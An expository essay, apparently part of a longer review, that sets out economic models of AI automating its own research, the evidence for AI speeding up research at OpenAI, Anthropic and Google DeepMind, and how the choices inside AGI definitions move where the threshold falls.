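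The harder it is to substitute one task for another, the more the weight of the automated work falls as AI gets faster. In a project that is 90% automated, with r = 1.5 and total effort calculated by the project formula, f × r starts at 1.35 and progress accelerates. But the tenth that isn't automated takes up a growing share of the time. Once the AI does its part 4.5 times as fast as at the start, the project runs 3.3 times as fast and the automated part takes only two thirds of the time. By then f × r has fallen to 1, so acceleration stops.

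The feedback could start again if AI learned to do more of the tasks. If the automated share of the original work had reached 99% by then, the AI's part would take about 96% of the remaining time and f × r would be back above 1.4. Whether bottlenecks stop the feedback therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that cause them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect partial automation to produce "growth spurts". AI might be excellent at speeding up low-level chip code, where a test immediately shows whether a change helped, but much less useful for inventing new model designs. Chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient. Once it reached that limit, progress would depend on the parts of the research that AI had not sped up.

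Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback to continue, as in the version of Chalmers's argument that doesn't require general intelligence. Progress on algorithms could therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness in most other jobs rose slowly. They note that narrow progress could also improve the broad abilities, for instance if a system that was good only at optimization discovered a way for models to learn from far less data.

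### Davidson's models

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has developed several of the main models of this process. In his 2023 model, usually called the compute-centric model, takeoff is the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do 100% of them. Takeoff therefore starts far below human-level AI and ends when AI reaches the human level. Cunningham and colleagues credit it as an early formal model of takeoff. Later work has concentrated on the automation of AI research itself.

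Davidson published two studies in 2025 of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, one with Daniel Eth and the other with Thomas Houlden. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the first study to mean that past discoveries don't make new ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate without additional feedback. On this reading, β is greater than zero in the formula above, so AI has to add to the research effort for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's model combines human and AI labour, and AI's share increases as the software becomes more efficient.

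*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of research sectors. Better software can speed up chip research, for example, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

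The 5% suggests that the other sectors can stay almost entirely human. But the simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, which is the hard part for a system below human level. It shows what could happen after one field is fully automated, but not how the field would reach that point.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which relies on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, progress would accelerate once AI did 83% of the work if r is 1.2, or 53% if r is 1.9. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are much wider than the range of central estimates. They run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the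 data are compatible with no acceleration even at full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure by a rougher method. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1.

They then ask how much research effort increases as AI improves, measuring AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, so this gain works out to about 9% a point, roughly 60% of the required increase.

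Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. However, 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit of each point seems to have been growing, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average implies. The exact size of the gap is unreliable because nobody has measured how research effort responds to a point on the index.

The true value of r could be higher or lower than the historical data suggest. Researchers improved their algorithms while computing power was also growing very fast, so they may have credited software with gains that needed the extra chips. That would make estimates of r too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published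 papers in each subfield, which could bias their estimate either way.

Chan and colleagues also point out that the estimates treat a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of AI researchers. A better AI may sometimes be worth much more than that, because no number of mediocre researchers can do the work of one brilliant one. For the same reason, a hundred thousand copies of a weak system below human level may add far less to research than one would expect from their number.

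*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, examines the best available study of software research in general and finds it inconclusive. Returns to research might be high enough for explosive growth, and the report recommends preparing for that possibility.

### How quickly the loop would run

Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. They use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

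This timing is sensitive to the values of λ and β. Their ratio, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between them determines how sharply. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, r would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold increase would take about 31 months by the same method. These lower values may be more realistic. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas in Ord's account of the standard theory, λ is 1 or below because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

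The length of each round matters too. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a comparison he later used against Christiano. When physicists started the reactor in Chicago in 1942, the number of neutrons grew by 0.06% per generation and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the same growth had come from the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

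Ord applies a similar idea to AI and calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. In the standard equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this depends on the form of the equations, because slightly different ones give growth that outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. And if each generation takes a fixed time, growth cannot become infinite, no matter how large the improvements. The main training run of a leading model can take three months or more, so to avoid that limit developers would have to keep shortening it or keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

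Nobody seriously expects infinite growth, and Ord does not argue that ruling it out means AI progress will be slow. In practice, a laboratory could automate all its research and still have to wait for training runs to finish.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that such rapid growth would last. He argues that the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person is extraordinary, and that its defenders have not offered evidence to match. He compares it to a 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would be infinite by 2026, when in fact growth slowed.

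One of his main objections is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

The models already include this effect as β. They can still predict acceleration because better AI software adds to the AI workforce, whereas a new drug does not help to discover the next one. This answers the objection only while r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, and they do not know how much progress is possible before then. Genewein and colleagues, who cite Thorstad, call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and expect an S-shaped curve in any finite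 system.

Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of the whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. This is the project formula applied to an algorithm. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Neither side has much evidence about which research tasks will resist automation. Even if Thorstad is right about bottlenecks, the change could still be enormous, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

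His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

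Davidson and colleagues can avoid this problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. Ord points out that the result is a "labour explosion" and that nobody has properly modelled an intelligence explosion. Their reply therefore supports the idea that AI research could become very fast, but does not show that AI would become as superior to people as people are to mice.

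The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate needs about 8.5 doublings of software quality, or a factor of roughly 360. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithms have already improved by more than that, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But making about half that gain in a year and a half would be new.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the evidence for growth without limit. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement.

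### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI research needs computing power to test ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other development. If AI increased the number of researchers a thousandfold but the number of chips stayed the same, most researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

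Suppose research effort includes experiments, with a weight of 40%. AI that replaced every human researcher would then raise f only to 0.6, and progress would accelerate only if r, measured against all research inputs, were above about 1.7.

It is unclear how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion.

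The reply is that researchers can often learn from small experiments. They already use results from small models to predict how larger ones will behave, and AI might improve those predictions or find tests that need less computing power. But some improvements barely show up in small models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power, but a laboratory that tested it only on a small scale would have seen fairly small gains and might have given up on it.

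Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past experience may make this difficulty look greater than it is, because researchers had ever more chips and looked for methods that made good use of them. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods and found them. This is plausible but hard to test, because no leading laboratory has had to work for long without an increase in computing power.

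In practice, the world's stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and revenue from AI can pay for more. But chip factories and data centres take years to build, so this loop is much slower than one in which a laboratory can use improved software immediately.

Two of the economists who worked on Cunningham's model wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, and a much cheaper start would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

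## What has been measured of AI systems doing AI research

Most of the evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies that build AI, because few outsiders can see the work. OpenAI, which has published the most detailed figures, estimated in November how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

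Success rates differed far more by type of work than between the two task lengths. They were 79% for checking training runs and 25% for inference code.

### How OpenAI estimated success

In the basic method OpenAI explained in September, another AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Task lengths are also estimates, since nobody timed a person doing the same jobs. OpenAI updated the method for its November comparison.

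Leaving out the uncertain cases probably overstates the agents' performance, because it is usually easy to tell whether a bug fix worked, but a poor interpretation of an experiment may go unnoticed for weeks.

A bigger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the share of delegated tasks that are easy rises from 5% to 43%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%. The success rate could have doubled because researchers learned which tasks to delegate, without any improvement in the agents. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this bias, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

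The bias can also go the other way. Researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve. OpenAI saw some sign of this in 2026, when its staff increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks, and it warned in November that its figures do not isolate changes in capability. The doubling from 23% to 46% therefore does not mean that the agents became twice as good, though better agents very likely explain some of the increase. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in METR's own tests of public models.

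The 46% figure covers only the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate, and they seldom delegate planning, so it doesn't measure AI's share of all research at OpenAI. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably by August. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

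### The automated research intern

OpenAI claimed in September to have built its research intern, which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The claim is credible if it means that agents can sometimes do several days' work with help, but much harder to defend if it means that a researcher can give an agent a week-long project and expect the agent to finish it without help.

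OpenAI also measured how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. There is no reason to think an agent accomplishes as much in a workday as a person does, because one researcher can leave several agents running on attempts that produce nothing useful. If it did, AI would have been doing about three quarters of the work.

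Spending has a similar weakness. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, but part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but research is very unlikely to have sped up that much.

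The number of experiments per researcher is a more relevant measure. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If the remaining 60% of the team could do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and people have badly misjudged how much AI helps them.

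### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known evidence of this comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

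AI made the developers 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR assigned the tasks at random, so the developers could not save the easy ones for AI. But the trial was small, and it tested people who knew their code extremely well, in large projects with high standards, using models that are now far out of date. The trial is no longer a useful estimate of how AI affects programmers' productivity. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured still matters, because much of the later evidence depends on people's estimates of their own productivity.

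METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thought these results probably understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some people refused to take part. The tasks on which AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Randomization had protected the first trial from this kind of selection, but it can't correct for tasks that developers never submit. METR has since been changing its methods, and one alternative is automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

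These trials do not show how much a 2026 agent speeds up AI research. They measured programming, which is only part of the job, and few researchers at a leading laboratory would now agree to work without AI on half of their tasks.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff produced about eight times as much code per person as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what this implies for research as a whole, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

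The approach weights coding by the share of a researcher's time it took before AI. In the simplest version of the formula, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive if coding used to take half of their time, and about 1.7 times as productive if it used to take a quarter.

But extra code might be useless without a matching amount of other work, such as deciding what to test. In that case, if coding used to take half their time, researchers who spent their time well could at most double their output of code, however fast AI made them. An eightfold increase would mean that most of the extra code was of little use. Some of it surely is, because people write programs they would not have bothered with before when coding takes almost no effort. A company can also try many more ideas without a larger share of them being good.

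Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. The LessWrong user wunan pointed to a system card, a document published with a new model, in which heavy users of Claude reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. Later, for Claude Mythos, staff reported the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues thought too high.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the question or saying how long people had spent answering it. Its low-confidence guess is that AI helped about as much as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast. METR (2026) made similar objections to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about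 the overall risk.

Redwood's guess, the OpenAI survey and the lower result from the code formula all suggest that AI makes researchers between 1.5 and 2 times as productive. I would not put much weight on their agreement, because none of them comes from an experiment and they refer to different months and different models.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 assessing how much its progress had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

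METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

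When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Faster progress alone does not show that AI is responsible. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier rate with AI's help and would be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier rate without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. However, METR thought that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

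An acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic can come from a good human idea. According to Epoch AI, progress on its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when developers began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI could do very little research then. When Claude Mythos Preview did much better than the earlier trend in 2026, Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify.

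The public can't check METR's judgment about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so publishing it all might not have settled what the cause was.

The company's public wording was more cautious. In August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

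METR's assessment is the strongest evidence so far that AI below the human level is speeding up AI development as a whole. Unlike lines of code or success rates, it measures the models that development produces. But it is an estimate for one company, and most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

### A closed loop: AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a much smaller example, but the cause is clear. The system uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program. It runs each new version, scores it automatically and bases further changes on the best ones.

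In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, had improved part of the software that trains Gemini. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made the operation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The work took days of automated experiments, compared with months for specialist engineers. Gemini therefore helped to train its successors, and a better Gemini can also improve AlphaEvolve.

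AlphaEvolve made one operation used in training 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1%. A 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of the operation's time, so the operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. Even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

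People chose these problems and wrote the tests. The loop was also slow. Google DeepMind estimated that such gains would take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. But the example shows that an AI can improve the process that produces it without having general research ability. AlphaEvolve needed many attempts and a reliable way to score them.

### What to measure besides benchmark scores

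Benchmarks are much easier to run than the studies described so far, and companies publish the results with nearly every new model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, explain why benchmarks are not enough. Most benchmarks related to AI research test software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas. They give the AI a clear goal, while in real research the goals are ambiguous, feedback is slow and messy, and the work has to fit in with other people's projects. They usually test the AI alone, although people and AI mostly work together. A score can also be too high because the answers were in the training data, and it can change with the tools the model is given.

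A rising score therefore shows that research automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Benchmarks also become useless once models reach the top score. METR had this problem when measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete, because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures, including better evaluations, and recommend using them in combination. Some of the others are:

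| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Trials of people alone, AI alone, and both together | Whether people still add anything to the AI's work |
| Researchers' time, tracked by software | Which activities AI has taken over, and how much time people spend checking it |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has moved from carrying out research to directing it |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Whether people catch the AI's mistakes |
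| Share of research spending that goes on computing | Whether companies are replacing labor with machines |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | How much a company trusts AI to act alone |

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. The share of a company's spending that goes to computing would rise if the company bought more chips for large training runs, even if its researchers did not use AI. If the researchers also spent less time writing code, automation would be a more likely explanation.

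Several of the measures concern oversight, which benchmarks of ability do not cover. If AI makes more of the important decisions while its work contains more defects, research might be going faster, but people would be losing control of its quality. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up research that makes models more capable. AI may help less with safety research because success there is harder to measure.

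The main obstacle is getting the data. Some measures, such as headcount and spending, need little more than accounting, but counting defects requires a company to track which work came from AI and go back to check it. Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep the results secret. For these cases, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

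### Verifiable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a dependable way to check the result, as with a proof or a faster program. A task is open-ended if people have to judge whether the result is good, or even what a good result would be.

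AI research includes both verifiable and open-ended problems. AlphaEvolve's problem was verifiable because a computer could time each solution. Deciding which of ten promising ideas deserves a month of computing power is open-ended, since the laboratory may never find out what the other nine would have achieved. If the gap between AI's performance on the two kinds of problem keeps growing, AI will do more and more of the verifiable work while people remain the bottleneck in the open-ended work.

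Published measurements may also make AI look more useful than it is, because verifiable work is easier to measure. OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress applies to well-specified tasks. It would be hard to tell from these figures whether an AI had become much better at open-ended research or had made no progress at it.

Verifiability does not fully explain where AI systems succeed, though. Code that serves a finished model is fairly easy to test, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at it only a quarter of the time. They did far better at monitoring training runs, which seems to call for more judgment, possibly because serving code has to work inside a large, complicated system, while monitoring often means recognising a familiar problem. There is also some evidence that AI can judge research ideas. In an early experiment that Chan, Padarath and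 colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. But somebody had already supplied both ideas and a way to score them.

### Which of Yudkowsky's epochs fits best

The evidence best fits Yudkowsky's third epoch, because AI does a good part of the work but people supply most of the creativity. The second epoch, in which AI's work does not noticeably speed up development, no longer fits. METR's lowest plausible estimate for Anthropic is 1.3 times the earlier pace, and even that would be a noticeable speedup if AI were the main cause.

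The case against the fourth epoch, in which AI and people make roughly the same kinds of improvement, is weaker. Different parts of a laboratory can be in different epochs at the same time, and some engineering work is already in the fourth. In a few places AI has gone further. AlphaEvolve worked on matrix multiplication, the kind of problem that specialist engineers solve, and found a better solution than theirs.

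It is also unclear how to count AI's contribution. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast and that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, then about 40% of its current progress would disappear without AI. By that measure, Anthropic may be well on its way to the fourth epoch, since Yudkowsky describes the third as one in which progress comes almost entirely from the programmers. But an AI that tests a researcher's ideas twice as fast can double the pace of progress without having any ideas of its own. If only ideas count as contributions, Anthropic may still be early in the third epoch.

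To decide between them, we would need to know where the ideas behind each new model came from. OpenAI's low figure for planning suggests that people still provide most of them. But the figure is a share of the agents' output, and an agent might change the direction of a project with a single sentence, which would barely affect the figure if millions of words of code followed.

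## The choices in a definition that move the threshold

Placing an AI in one of Yudkowsky's epochs requires evidence about who does the research. Deciding whether it is AGI also requires a definition, and people who agree on the evidence can reach opposite verdicts if their definitions differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) evaluates the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It compares five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance and failed under three other kinds. Under economic definitions, there was too little evidence of AI replacing workers to decide.

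Aguilera Briones sorted and scored the definitions alone, so someone else might count differently. But the disagreement clearly arises because "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which people, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets. Each of these choices can raise or lower the threshold by a lot.

### Which people the AI has to match

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. This is a low bar for specialised work, because the median adult cannot write software or interpret an X-ray. The writer Benjamin Todd objects in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists for such jobs. An AI that programs better than a random adult may therefore still be no use to a software company.

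Shane Legg defines AGI at two levels of human ability. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, his "minimal AGI" would handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so by his estimate the choice of human standard alone moves the date by several years.

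A definition can also compare AI with an organization. Genewein and colleagues place the threshold for superintelligence above groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

Definitions usually compare the machine with a different person for each task, which makes them stricter than they sound. A machine that matches a skilled lawyer at law and a skilled engineer at engineering does something that hardly any person can. Even the median is a demanding standard if it applies to every ability. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Fourati (2025) points out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that human abilities tend to be correlated. But even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would qualify. A machine could therefore fail this test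 and still perform better overall than most people.

### Which tasks count

Early descriptions of human-level machines included physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. If a definition counts only cognitive tasks, a system could meet it without a robot body.

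Economic definitions such as OpenAI's count only work that people pay for. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that such definitions make AGI a property of the world instead of the AI system. An AI might know enough to run a large medical trial, but if society does not allow it to experiment on people, it cannot outperform a medical researcher. No laboratory test of the system would reveal this limit.

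They also point out that the value of work changes. When AI makes a task cheap, people move to tasks it cannot yet do. Suppose AI outperforms people at tasks that make up 60% of the value of all work. If competition then cuts the price of those tasks by two thirds and nothing else changes, the tasks make up only a third of the total value. The AI would no longer outperform people at most economically valuable work, although it had not become any worse.

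### How to combine the scores

Once researchers have chosen the people and the tasks, they still have to turn many results into one verdict. Suppose they test a system in ten domains, and it scores 120% of human level in eight, 50% in one and 10% in one.

| Rule | Result | Is it AGI if the bar is human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 102% | Yes |
| Average with each score capped at 100% | 86% | No |
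| Lowest score | 10% | No |
| Number of domains passed | 8 of 10 | Yes if the definition requires "most", no if it requires "all" |

The plain average is above 100% because the eight strong domains exceed 100% by a combined 160 points, while the two weak ones fall short by a combined 140. Averaging makes sense only if strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent mathematics will not help an assistant whose long-term memory is too weak to retain its client's instructions.

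Capping the scores removes the surplus. The capped average can reach 100% only if every domain does, so as a test for AGI it always gives the same result as the lowest score. As a measure of progress it differs, since this system looks nearly finished by its capped average but barely started by its lowest score.

Definitions differ between "most" and "all" even within one company. In a list compiled by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, Google DeepMind requires AGI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires it to have all human cognitive capabilities. The system in the example meets the company's definition but not his. Counting domains also doesn't show how badly the system does in the two it fails, because the result would still be eight out of ten if both scores fell to zero.

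Fourati treats several of these rules as members of one family, the generalized means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p determines how much high scores can make up for low ones. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. With capped scores, the system in the example gets 86%, 74%, 50% and 10% respectively.

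Fourati applied the formula to published scores for GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains and got 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, long-term memory storage. Because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, Fourati replaced it with about a millionth of the full score. The geometric mean depends heavily on this replacement value, which isn't a measured score. A value of 1% would have raised the result from 16% to about 40%.

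Fourati's preferred score is the average of M(p) for p between −1 and 1, which is 24% for GPT-5. He notes that this is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. The similarity is weak support for his score, since the two percentages measure different things and the score depends on the range of p chosen.

### Reliability and autonomy

A system that can do a task may still fail at it half the time. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. These figures are time horizons, which measure a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. By this measure, the same model looks about ten times less capable under the stricter standard.

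Even 80% is low for many jobs. Six 70-minute tasks fill a seven-hour working day. If the AI has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task and the results are independent, it completes all six only 26% of the time. But people make mistakes too, so a fair comparison needs their success rate on the same tasks, which many benchmarks do not provide.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) includes reliability in its formal definition of AGI. A system must reach a set score on at least a set share of tasks, and small changes to a task, such as different wording, must not lower its score by much. The second condition would be hard for the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* to meet, since their scores fell when they had to answer consistently.

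Autonomy matters most in long projects. Todd gives the example of organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Finding contractors, comparing quotes and choosing paint are easy, but someone has to keep the project going for weeks and notice when the contractor stops answering. If a person manages the project and gives each task to an AI, the AI may succeed at every task without being able to manage the project itself. That AI could meet a definition based on separate tasks and still fail OpenAI's, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

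### Cost, speed and tools

Todd reads OpenAI's definition as requiring that employers would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job. That preference depends on price as well as ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that, on current trends, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI that costs 16 times as much as a human worker today would cost the same in two years. If the definition of AGI includes affordability, a system could become AGI without becoming more capable.

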